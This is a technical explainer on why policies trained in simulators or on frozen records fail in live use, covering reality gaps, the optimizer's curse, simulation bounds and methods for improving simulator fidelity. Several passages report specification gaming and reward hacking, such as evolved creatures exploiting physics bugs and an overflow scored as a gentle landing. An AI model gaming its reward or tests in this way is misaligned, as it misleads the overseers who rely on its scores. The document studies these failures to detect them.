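# Exploiting the Simulator: Why Models Trained in Simulated or Frozen Environments Fail Live, and How to Detect It Before Release

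## Simulators, frozen records and live systems: what fails between them

In machine learning, a simulator is a stand-in for part of the world, where developers train or test a system before it acts in the real one. Walking robots practise in physics engines, trading programs run on past prices, and software agents click through copies of websites. The reasons are mostly practical. A physics engine can run thousands of robots at once, and a robot that falls over inside one breaks nothing. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) built browser imitations of everyday phone apps because researchers cannot easily reset a live account, and cannot copy it hundreds of times or take back a bank transfer an agent has sent. But every stand-in differs from what it replaces, and systems that score well inside one sometimes fail outside it.

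A policy is a rule, usually a trained model, that chooses actions based on observations. A predictor only outputs a forecast or estimate, and can work alone or as part of a policy. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, using a reward that scores each step with a number. The return of a policy π, written J(π), is the expected total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

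### Three kinds of stand-in

Programmers write hand-built simulators rule by rule. A physics engine, for example, computes forces and contacts over short time steps. MobileGym is also hand-built. Its 28 imitation apps keep all their data in a structured file, so a program can check exactly whether the agent sent the right message to the right person.

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network trained to predict the next state. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so small errors can grow over a long run. For this reason, Wu and colleagues think that phone simulators that generate each screen as an image are less suitable for reinforcement learning.

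A frozen environment is a fixed copy of part of the world, such as market history, a web snapshot, or a code repository at one date. Its contents are real, but they do not react to what a model does. A large purchase would have moved the live price, but the price in the replay stays the same. A backtest runs a strategy or a forecaster on past events as if they were still to come. Backtests suffer from leakage, meaning information that would not have been available at the moment of decision. For example, a web snapshot leaks if it holds an article written after the election that the forecaster is supposed to predict.

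An artefact is any feature of the simulator or frozen environment that the live system lacks, such as the later article or a physics engine's rounding error.

### Where the stand-in and the live system can differ

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences between simulation and reality by where they arise in the decision loop: observation, action, transition or reward. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to language agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools.

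Observation is what the policy sees. Simulated depth cameras typically return ideal distances (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*), while real ones return noisy ones and leave blind patches at the edges of objects. A language agent observes text, and tool-calling benchmarks mostly supply that text in English. Liu and colleagues cite a multilingual test in which error rates rose from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 when requests were in Chinese. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool but filled in its parameters in Chinese where the software expected English.

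The action a policy chooses can also differ from the action that takes place. In most robot simulators, a motor delivers the commanded torque at once, but a real motor lags and its gears have play. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) put a software layer between phone agents and an emulated phone to silently drop some taps and delay others. This did comparatively little harm, because the agents usually tapped again when the screen did not change.

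A transition is what happens next in the environment. Physics engines save computing time by treating contact between objects as a handful of points with simplified friction, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the real object. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) intercepted each language agent's first tool call and returned an error, such as a timeout or a "too many requests" message. The right response was to try again with the correct tool. One small model gave up in 47% of its failed cases, often telling the user to try later.

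Reward is the hardest of the four headings to separate from the others. A robot's simulated reward may depend on an exact count of collisions that no sensor on the real machine can supply. For language agents, a benchmark may reward only the right answer, while in live use the time and money spent also matter. Zhou and colleagues apply the heading more loosely, testing a decoy tool whose name suggests that it is cheap or fast, although its description lists a higher cost. The name misled the models. This could equally be called an observation problem, so the four headings work better as a checklist than as mutually exclusive categories.

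How much each kind of difference matters depends on the agent. Across 21 models, Zhou and colleagues found that noisy text lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, tool errors by about 30 and misleading tool descriptions by about 40. The eight phone agents in the *AndroidReality* tests lost between 13 and 36 points overall, and changes to the look of the screen did the largest and most uniform damage. The two findings are compatible because a language model can read through a typo, but a phone agent that has learned where a button sits will keep tapping the old spot after the font grows. In both studies, researchers injected the faults, in Zhou's case into every first tool call, so the figures measure how badly agents cope with a fault, not how often they would meet one in live use.

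### Shift and exploitation

All the failures in the last few paragraphs can happen to a policy that nobody optimised against the simulator's mistakes. In that case they are ordinary distribution shift, where the policy performs badly because live conditions differ from those in training. Exploitation is a narrower term for a gain in simulated score that comes from an artefact or a simulator error and disappears in live use. The term does not imply that the model intended it.

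To separate the two, start with the reality gap of a policy, which is its simulated return minus its live return:

G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_live(π)

Da and colleagues define the gap as performance in simulation minus live performance. Aljalbout and colleagues reserve "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments and measure the performance gap as an absolute value. The sign is worth keeping, because a policy that does better live than in simulation has a negative gap, which is not a concern.

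Now fix a reference policy π_ref before looking at any simulated scores. Its gap measures shift. Let π* be the policy that training or selection picked for its high simulated score. Exploitation is the extra gap:

exploitation = G(π*) − G(π_ref)

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The corridor takes 20 seconds in both the simulator and the building. The other route takes 12 seconds in the simulator, where it goes through an open door, but that door is locked in the building. The return is minus the delivery time, and a failed delivery counts as 60 seconds.

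| Policy | Simulated return | Live return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (reference) | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Door (highest simulated score) | −12 | −60 | 48 |

Shift is 0 and exploitation is 48. If a slippery floor in the real corridor adds 3 seconds, the reference gap becomes 3 and exploitation falls to 45.

The slippery floor alone would have done little harm to the choice of route, since the corridor would still beat a locked door. The door error reverses the order, so the door route ranks first in simulation but last in the building. This is a failure of predictivity, which is how well scores in simulation predict the scores, or the ranking, of policies in live use. Training the robot across many randomly drawn versions of the building, with the door shut in some of them, would be domain randomisation.

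A small gap does not prove that the simulator is accurate. If the error were reversed, with the door locked in simulation but open in the building, the robot would take the corridor. The gap would be 0, but every delivery would waste 8 seconds without anyone noticing.

The split also depends on the reference. If an engineer had written "always use the door" before anyone ran the simulator, and used that as the reference, its gap would be 48 and exploitation would be zero. So the reference should be something that already works live, and several references are better than one.

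The MobileGym experiment comes close to a measured case. Wu and colleagues trained a small open model in their simulator and tested it on real phones before and after training, using a subset of 59 tasks. The gain on the phones was 95.1% of the gain in simulation. Training therefore widened the gap between simulator and phones by 4.9% of the simulated gain, which would be fewer than three tasks even if training had turned all 59 from failure to success. So there was little exploitation, though the subset was small and the simulator was carefully built. Wu and colleagues call the result an existence proof.

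*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examined why image classifiers lost accuracy on freshly collected photographs. Either the new photographs differed from the old ones, or years of tuning against one test set had overfitted the models to it. If overfitting were the cause, later models, which had been tuned more, should have lost some of their lead over earlier ones on the new photographs. Their lead grew instead, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to differences in the photographs. A large gap between test and live performance is therefore not evidence of exploitation by itself. However, tuning by hand is much weaker optimization than a training run that queries a simulator millions of times.

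Research on reward hacking also compares a policy with a fixed reference, but uses a different threshold. In reward hacking, a policy scores well on a stand-in for the intended reward and badly on the reward itself. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking when its true reward falls below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the condition. The robot at the locked door meets it, with a true reward of −60 against −20 for the base policy. A policy that gains 10 points over the base policy in simulation but only 4 live exploits the simulator, because the gap between its simulated and live scores is 6 points wider, but it isn't reward hacking by this definition, because its live score still improves.

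### Early cases: simulated creatures

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims bred virtual creatures from jointed blocks, keeping those that moved best and varying them over many generations. Some of them exploited errors in the simulated physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such failures from this and similar work. Sims's first engine turned accelerations into motion with the Euler method, which assumes that the rate of change at the start of each time step holds until the next. The resulting error is small for typical motion but accumulates for very fast motion, so selection favoured swimmers that twitched small body parts, gaining energy from the accumulated error. Creatures bred for jumping knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims's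 web page on the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a reel of outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Selection came to favor bodies with only a few cells. With the longer steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the physics engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed the cells back out, and these repeated pushes moved the robot across the floor. In a 1997 project on brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier, Robert Feldt got near-perfect solutions almost immediately. The solutions applied a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

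Another of Sims's failures looks similar but came from the reward he had written. He rewarded average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A real body of that shape would fall too, so simulated and live scores would roughly agree. The reality gap would therefore be small, and a better physics engine would not have fixed the problem.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes show that exploits occur in many unrelated engines, but not how often. The problem also appeared in Habitat, a much later simulator for indoor navigation, which let robots slide along walls.

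### Leftover drift and live drift

One anecdote in the collection does not involve physics. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that would learn, during a simulated lifetime, which foods were poisonous, but they had accidentally made food and poison always alternate. The networks that evolved ignored the items and alternated between eating and not eating, which gave perfect results. The researchers fixed the problem by shuffling the order of the items.

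Recorded history contains many regularities like this, and many of them are trends. Leftover drift is a trend, or a piece of information from a later date, that remains in the training environment and raises a policy's score without making it more skilled. For example, a policy that always buys will score well in a replay of ten years when share prices mostly rose.

Live drift is change in the real system after someone has built the simulator or recorded the data. Robot joints wear, and apps change their layout with each version. The provider of a software tool may rename a parameter, so calls that worked last month return an error. Zhou and colleagues inject this fault, among others.

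Leftover drift and live drift are easy to confuse because both widen the gap between simulated and live returns. Leftover drift raises the simulated return. It is already present at training, so a developer can look for it by shuffling the record where order should not matter, or by checking whether a crude rule such as "always buy" scores just as well. Live drift lowers the live return later, and inspecting the record will not reveal it, because the record may have been accurate when someone made it.

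Live drift tends to count mostly as shift, because a change such as an app update will often hurt the reference policy along with the trained one. Leftover drift tends to count mostly as exploitation. For example, a rising market in the replay raises the score of a policy that training has tuned to buy, but not the reference policy's score unless it also happens to buy.

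## Why optimisation finds a simulator's errors

Rearranging the definition of the reality gap gives J_sim(π) = J_live(π) + G(π), so a policy's simulated score is its live return plus the simulator's error about that policy. Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score therefore selects for both high live return and simulator error that inflates the score, and the score does not show how much each contributes.

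### Choosing the best of many scores

Suppose a trading firm backtests N strategies that all have the same true value, and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise. Each score is unbiased, but the firm picks the highest, which usually belongs to a strategy that got lucky. On average, the highest score exceeds the true value by 1.54 standard deviations of the noise when N is 10, by 2.51 when N is 100 and by 3.24 when N is 1,000. If the noise in annual returns has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of 1,000 strategies with a true return of zero will appear to earn about 16% a year on average. In finance, the deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of strategies tried.

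Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name, with business decisions in mind. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, is short and does not need normal noise. Write V for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V_a − μ_a ≥ V_a − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

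The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than a. If the estimates are unbiased, V_b − μ_b averages zero, so the overestimate for the chosen option averages at least zero.

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal, reaching 0.85 standard deviations with three options. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.21 and the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time. The 2006 paper had printed 0.22 and 0.05 instead of 0.54 and 0.21 because of a mistake in its simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed the error.

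The same thing happens when scores build up over many rounds. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) splits the bias for equally good models into one contribution per round. Each contribution is how much one more noisy result raises the expected top total. It is never negative, and it is close to zero when one model is far ahead, because another round is then unlikely to change the leader.

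Errors that all options share do much less damage. If a physics engine sets gravity too low and this adds 5 points to every policy's score, the ranking stays the same. A reference policy would also gain those 5 points, so they count as shift. Only the part of the error that differs between policies can produce exploitation. This may partly explain why years of tuning against the ImageNet test set did so little harm, since image classifiers tend to make many of the same mistakes.

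Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation before ranking the options, which removes the disappointment if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from. For a simulator, the prior would have to describe how wrong the simulator is about policies that nobody has run live.

Simulators are also worse than noisy backtests in some respects. More runs average noise away, but a physics engine that lets a robot's foot sink into the floor does so in every run, so a million runs only measure the wrong score more precisely. Gradient-based training adjusts a policy step by step towards a higher score, even when that leads to an error, so the policies it produces are not N independent draws. The errors also need not be normally distributed. The overflow in Feldt's aircraft brakes was a single enormous error. The 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates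 therefore illustrate the effect but do not limit its size.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the argument to robot training. Their simulator has physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients, whose real values are unknown, so they treat ξ as a draw from a probability distribution. A policy with settings θ earns the return J(θ, ξ), and its true return J(θ) is the average over the whole distribution. In practice a developer samples n versions of the simulator and maximises the average over those:

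Ĵ_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξ_i)

For a policy fixed in advance this estimate is unbiased, so E[Ĵ_n(θ)] = J(θ). The bias enters when the developer takes the maximum:

1. In any sample, the best score is at least as high as the score of any fixed policy: max Ĵ_n ≥ Ĵ_n(θ).
2. Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives E[max Ĵ_n] ≥ J(θ).
3. This is true for every θ, including the truly best one, θ*. So E[max Ĵ_n] ≥ max J.

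The last line is a case of Jensen's inequality, because the expected maximum is at least the maximum of the expectation. The difference between the two is the simulation optimisation bias, which is zero only if the same policy is best in every sample.

The bias compares the best simulated score with the best return that any policy could really achieve. The policy that training picked, θ_n, usually falls short of that return, and the shortfall J(θ*) − J(θ_n) is its optimality gap. The developer's average disappointment is the sum of the two:

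E[Ĵ_n(θ_n) − J(θ_n)] = simulation optimisation bias + expected optimality gap

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult. Someone is on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, in a catapult that will fire straight up, and wants to fly as low as possible. The only control is the spring's extension θ. The maximum height is

h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg)

where k is the spring's stiffness, x its pre-extension, m the mass (1 kg) and g the planet's gravity. On Mars k is 1,000 N/m, x is 0.5 m and g is 3.71 m/s². On Venus they are 3,000 N/m, 1.5 m and 8.87 m/s². The planet is Venus with probability 0.7. An extension of 1.5 m is perfectly safe on Venus but gives a flight of 135 m on Mars, while 0.5 m is safe on Mars and gives 169 m on Venus. The best compromise is about 1.25 m, for an average flight of 30.1 m.

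Now suppose the simulator holds a single sampled planet. If that planet is Venus, the optimiser sets 1.5 m and reports a height of zero, but the true average is 40.4 m because of the times the planet is Mars. If the sample is Mars, the optimiser again reports zero, and the true average is 118.4 m. Averaged over many samples, the heights are:

| Planets sampled | Simulated height of chosen setting | Best achievable height | True height of chosen setting |
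|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 30.1 m | 63.8 m |
| 2 | 15.8 m | 30.1 m | 45.5 m |
| 30 | 29.2 m | 30.1 m | 31.1 m |

The simulator models both planets correctly and samples them without bias. The estimate is too optimistic only because the catapult is tuned to the planets that happened to be sampled.

For 30 planets, Muratore and colleagues report a bias of 0.911 m. They describe this as the extra height of a real shot, but their formula defines it as the difference between the simulated height and the best achievable height. The extra height of a real shot is the optimality gap, which is almost the same size here. Together, the two differences make the simulated height about 1.8 m too low.

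Muratore and colleagues also prove that the bias never grows, on average, as the sample gets larger. Their training method, SPOTA, relies on this and adds simulated worlds until an estimate of the optimality gap is small enough. However, the proof assumes that the real system comes from the distribution the developer sampled, which they acknowledge nobody can guarantee for a physical robot. If the catapult is on Jupiter, no number of samples from Mars and Venus will remove the error. Systematic errors, such as leaving out the play in a gear, are in addition to the bias in the table.

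### How one-step errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how much a simulator's one-step errors can change a policy's return. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an algorithm that builds a model of its environment while exploring. Their version gives the limit only to an order of magnitude. In their proof, halving the permitted error in the return requires cutting the one-step error to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many visits to each state.

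Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma with its constants. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount factor. Let ε_R be the largest error in the reward for one step. Let ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, added up over all possible next states. Moving 1% of the probability from one state to another gives ε_T = 0.02, because one state loses what the other gains. For any policy, the true value V and the simulated value V̂ then satisfy

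|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 100 steps, and the highest possible value is also 100. A reward error of 0.01 can change the value by at most 1. By this formula, a simulator that misplaces 1% of the transition probability at each step can get the value wrong by 99. The horizon enters twice because a wrong transition can occur at any of roughly 100 steps and then affect the rewards of the next 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that transition errors matter more than reward errors.

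The 99 is too pessimistic. The usual proof lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% at every step, until it has misplaced more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is the share of probability that the two systems still have in common. Each step keeps at least 99% of it, so about half could be gone after 69 steps. This gives a smaller bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

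For γ = 0.99 and no error in the reward, the two bounds are as follows.

| Probability misplaced per step | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

A two-state example reaches the smaller bound exactly, so no general bound can be tighter. In the example, a walking robot earns 1 for each step it stays on its feet. The simulated robot never falls, while the real one has a 1% chance of falling at each step and cannot get up. The simulated return is 100 and the live return is 50.3, even though the simulator matches reality on 99% of individual steps.

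These bounds hold for one policy run in both systems. If a developer optimises a policy in the simulator, its real value can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one. Twice 49.7 is nearly the whole range of possible values. This is a worst case, and many errors do no harm, such as confusing two equally good states. But optimisation favours policies whose value the simulator greatly overestimates, so a simulator's accuracy on ordinary policies is weak evidence of its accuracy on the one that training selects.

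### Where the data run out

The simulation lemma assumes that the limit on one-step error holds in every state and for every action. This isn't guaranteed for a learned simulator. Developers usually test it on recorded data, which measures its average error only in the states the data contains. The survey on model-based reinforcement learning gives a second version of the lemma for this situation. The bound in this version adds the model's error on the data to a term for the divergence between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. Training in the simulator changes the policy being evaluated, so the divergence can grow even though the simulator stays the same.

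If a neural network learns to simulate driving from the logs of careful drivers, it has little data on sharp bends taken at high speed. It will still predict a next state for them, and nothing in its training prevents it from predicting that the car holds the road at any speed. If it does, fast cornering scores well, and training leads the policy to take more bends at higher speeds, where the network has even less data. If the network instead wrongly predicted a crash at moderate speed, the policy would slow down, and the error would have little effect on its score.

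Feeding each prediction back in as the next input makes this worse. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the system amplifies existing error by 10% per step. After 50 steps the total error is 0.01 × (1.1⁵⁰ − 1)/0.1, or about 11.6, more than a thousand times the one-step error. If the system instead shrinks existing error by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 0.1. How fast errors compound therefore depends on the system being simulated, since a pole balanced on a cart amplifies small differences, while a room with a thermostat corrects them. The calculation also tends to understate the total because it assumes a constant one-step error, and predictions usually get worse as they drift away from the data.

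Live data correct only some of these errors. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) considers a retailer that sets its orders with a simulator built from past sales. If a store sells out, the retailer does not learn whether a larger order would also have sold. When demand changes only for order sizes that the policy never uses, refitting the simulator to the store's own sales does not reveal the change. The loss relative to the best fixed policy then grows with the square of the time horizon. An action that the simulator overrates is easier to discover because the policy will take it and get a poor result, though with a real car that result could be a crash.

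### Predictors that tie on held-out data

Machine-learning developers usually guard against overfitting by testing on held-out data, examples they set aside during training. This catches a predictor that has memorised its training examples but can miss one that relies on an artefact, because held-out examples from the same simulator or record contain the artefact too.

Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. A shortcut works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but failed when the objects moved, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes.

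A related problem is underspecification, described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on held-out images, but their accuracy varied much more on deliberately altered images.

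Two predictors can score exactly the same in simulation and still perform differently live, so this failure does not require an overestimated winning score, as the optimizer's curse does. Suppose a delivery robot must recognise open doors, and the simulator draws a shadow beside every open door. One predictor uses the shadow and another uses the shape of the doorway, and both are right on 99% of new simulated images. In a building with different lighting, the shadow predictor fails. Changing the lighting in the simulator would reveal the difference, but generating another million images in the same way would not.

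## View one: make the simulator more faithful

The delivery robot's door route scored best because the door was open in the simulator but is locked in the building. Locking the simulated door removes the exploit without any change to the training algorithm. Those who put fidelity first generalise from cases like this. If a simulator matched the live system exactly, the gap G(π) would be zero for every policy, and no amount of optimisation could produce exploitation.

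They also argue that the alternatives limit performance. A policy that must cope with many versions of a simulator has to be cautious, which is why Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), who wanted a humanoid robot to jump and kick, object to domain randomisation in *ASAP*. A policy held back from optimising fully gives up real gains along with false ones. Repairing the simulator lets a policy use everything the machine can do, and every later policy benefits from the same repair.

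### Fitting the physics to measurements

System identification means choosing a simulator's physical parameters so it reproduces measurements from the real machine. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) describes a simple version for a robot arm and hand. The researchers command each joint to follow sine waves and record how it moves. They then replay the commands in simulation and adjust the simulated joint's stiffness and damping until its motion matches the recording as closely as possible.

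In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) fit a simulator to whole walking robots. They suspend each robot so that its legs swing freely, then drive all the joints at once with waves of rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. Each joint has four unknowns (inertia, damping, friction and a position offset) and the robot has one overall delay, so a robot with 12 joints has 49 unknowns. An evolutionary search runs 4,096 copies of the simulator with different values and favours those with the smallest squared error between simulated and measured joint positions. The search takes 10 to 24 hours, and for two of the robots it put the delay at 7.5 milliseconds.

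Policies trained in the fitted simulators walked on the real robots even though training did not randomise the joint dynamics. Training still varied the ground friction and pushed the robots. One of the robots, the four-legged ANYmal, used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than it did with earlier methods.

A good fit does not guarantee correct parameters. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table, where the resistance could come from a heavy block or a rough surface. A 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.25 both take 4.9 newtons to push at a steady speed. A simulator with the wrong pair passes every steady pushing test, but if a policy learns to lift the block, the simulated lifting force is wrong by a factor of two.

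### Learned actuator models

System identification can only adjust terms that the model already contains. ANYmal's motors drive its legs through springs, and an earlier analytical model of these joints needed nearly a hundred parameters. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced that model with a small neural network that predicts a joint's torque. The network's inputs are the joint's velocity and position error (the difference between commanded and actual position), both now and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. This short history lets the network infer delays and internal motor states that no sensor measures.

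To collect training data, they moved the robot's feet in sine waves of many frequencies and disturbed the robot by hand. Less than four minutes of this gave over a million samples. In the simulator, a physics engine computes the motion of the body and its contact with the ground, and the network supplies the torques. The network's average error on held-out data was 0.74 newton metres, against 3.55 for a model that assumes an ideal motor, which delivers any torque instantly.

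Hwangbo and colleagues then used the same procedure to train policies with three actuator models. Policies trained with the ideal motor or with an analytical model, which the team had spent more than a week tuning, could not take one step on the real robot without falling, while the policy trained with the network walked. A separate policy for fast running reached 1.58 metres per second in simulation and 1.5 on the robot, beating the robot's previous record by 25%.

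Training also varied the robot's masses by up to 15%. This amount of randomisation could not make up for a bad actuator model, but it may have helped the policy trained with a good one, so the experiment does not show that fidelity is enough by itself. It is unclear how much of the failure was exploitation, because nobody measured the gap of a fixed reference policy in each simulator. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect unmodelled delays, which could have made almost any policy shake.

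### Correcting a physics engine with a residual model

A residual model keeps the physics engine and learns only the engine's error. *World Translation* (2026) distinguishes corrections to the simulator's output (the predicted next state) from corrections to its input (the action). Both kinds rely on recent observations to reveal whatever hidden factor causes the error.

Gao and colleagues correct the input. They first train a policy in the ordinary simulator, run it on a real humanoid and record the states and actions. A second network, Δ, then learns to adjust each recorded action so that the simulator moves to the state that the real robot reached:

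s_{t+1} = f_sim(s_t, a_t + Δ(s_t, a_t))

If the simulated motors are too strong, Δ learns to weaken the leg commands, and a jump that failed on the robot now fails in simulation too. The researchers freeze Δ, continue training the policy in the corrected simulator, and deploy the policy without Δ.

The comparison used a second simulator in place of reality. Over one second of replayed motion, a network that corrected the simulator's output matched the body's pose slightly better than Δ did, with an average error of 21.5 mm against 22.9 mm. System identification left an error of 41.5 mm. But the output correction placed the body as a whole less accurately than Δ, at 68 mm against 38 mm, so which simulator was more faithful depended on the measure. Policies fine-tuned with the output correction completed only 67% of the hardest motions, while those from the other two methods completed all of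 them. One possible reason for the difference is that an action corrected by Δ still passes through the physics engine, whereas a corrected state can be one that no physical body could reach.

On the real robot, they compared Δ only with an uncorrected policy. With Δ, tracking error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a motion outside Δ's training data. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) also tries correcting the motor torque, which a network can adjust at every physics step rather than only when the policy picks an action.

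### Rebuilding real scenes from camera data

The methods so far correct the simulated robot, but its surroundings can be wrong too. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a growing set of techniques that build a simulated scene from images of a real one. First, software combines views from several camera positions into a 3D shape, or a trained network estimates the whole shape from a single photograph. The scene then needs moving parts, such as a hinged cupboard door, and physical properties, such as the weight of a box. Finally, a rendering model learned from the photographs produces realistic images from new viewpoints, so a camera-based policy can train in the scene.

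Reconstructing appearance is the most successful part. Inferring how objects move is harder, especially if nothing moved during the recording, and Aljalbout and colleagues say a considerable gap remains. A scan of the delivery robot's building would put the door in the right place but would not show that it was locked.

### Video world models

A video world model replaces the physics engine with a learned simulator. It takes the latest camera images and the robot's next action and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses these to choose another action, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to model friction or build a scene by hand, but the model has all the problems of learned simulators, including errors that compound over a long run.

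*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses compounding errors directly. A video model usually trains on real past frames but runs on frames it generated itself, so it meets mistakes it never saw in training. Training it on long runs of its own output exposes it to those mistakes, but the recorded next frame then no longer follows from the generated scene, and the model's output matches the robot's actions less closely. *RoboWorld* compromises by giving the model past frames that it has denoised in a single step, mixed with noisy versions of real frames.

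They ran eight existing robot policies in the video model, starting from the first images of real trials, and a vision-language model scored each run from 0 to 5. Across 4,186 runs, the policies' scores correlated at 0.989 with their results on a real-world leaderboard. A policy gets partial credit if it picks up the right object and the video model then makes the object vanish. This compensates for a simulator error that would lower the policy's score, but exploitation relies on errors that raise it.

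Other results are similar. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model preserved the ranking of policies and reproduced arm movements well, but had trouble with objects the arm touched. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, with the simulated scores slightly higher. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, also describes such models as more useful for ranking policies than for predicting exact success rates.

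These correlations are good evidence about policies that nobody optimised against the video model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an artefact. None of the eight policies was trained inside RoboWorld, so their results can't show whether RoboWorld would correctly rank one that was.

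### Removing the old algorithm from a recorded trace

Replaying recorded data can give wrong results even when the data is exact. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in video streaming, where an algorithm picks the picture quality of each short chunk of video. Developers usually test a new algorithm by replaying the download speeds (throughput) that past viewers got, but those speeds depended partly on the old algorithm's choices. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so the recorded speed may be lower for small, low-quality chunks than for large ones on the same line.

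The remedy needs data from a randomised trial, in which chance decides which algorithm each viewer gets. Suppose that throughput is a hidden network condition u multiplied by a factor that depends on the chosen quality, a_low or a_high. One algorithm always picks low quality and its viewers average 2 megabits per second. Another always picks high quality and its viewers average 3.2. Because chance assigned the viewers, both groups have the same network conditions on average, so the difference must come from the choice of quality:

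a_high / a_low = 3.2 / 2 = 1.6

A viewer who got 3 megabits per second at low quality would therefore have got about 4.8 at high quality. Ordinary replay predicts that a 10-megabit high-quality chunk would take 3.3 seconds to download, but the corrected estimate is 2.1 seconds. If the player had 3 seconds of video in its buffer, ordinary replay would wrongly predict a stall.

Real networks have more than one hidden condition, and real algorithms change their choices as they go. For r hidden factors and A possible actions, the proof by Alomar and colleagues needs at least A × r sufficiently different algorithms. Their working version drops this guarantee and trains three neural networks:

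1. An extractor estimates the hidden condition from the recorded throughput and the chosen quality.
2. A discriminator tries to guess from this estimate which algorithm the viewer had.
3. A predictor uses the estimate and an action to forecast the player's next state.

Training rewards the extractor when the predictor is accurate and the discriminator fails. If the discriminator does no better than chance, it can detect no sign of the old algorithm in the estimated conditions. To test a new algorithm, CausalSim replays these conditions instead of the recorded throughput.

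Alomar and colleagues used more than 230,000 sessions from Puffer, a research streaming service that assigns algorithms to viewers at random. They left out one algorithm at a time and predicted how often its streams would stall. CausalSim's errors were between 2% and 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay, but it ranked two algorithms with similar performance in the wrong order.

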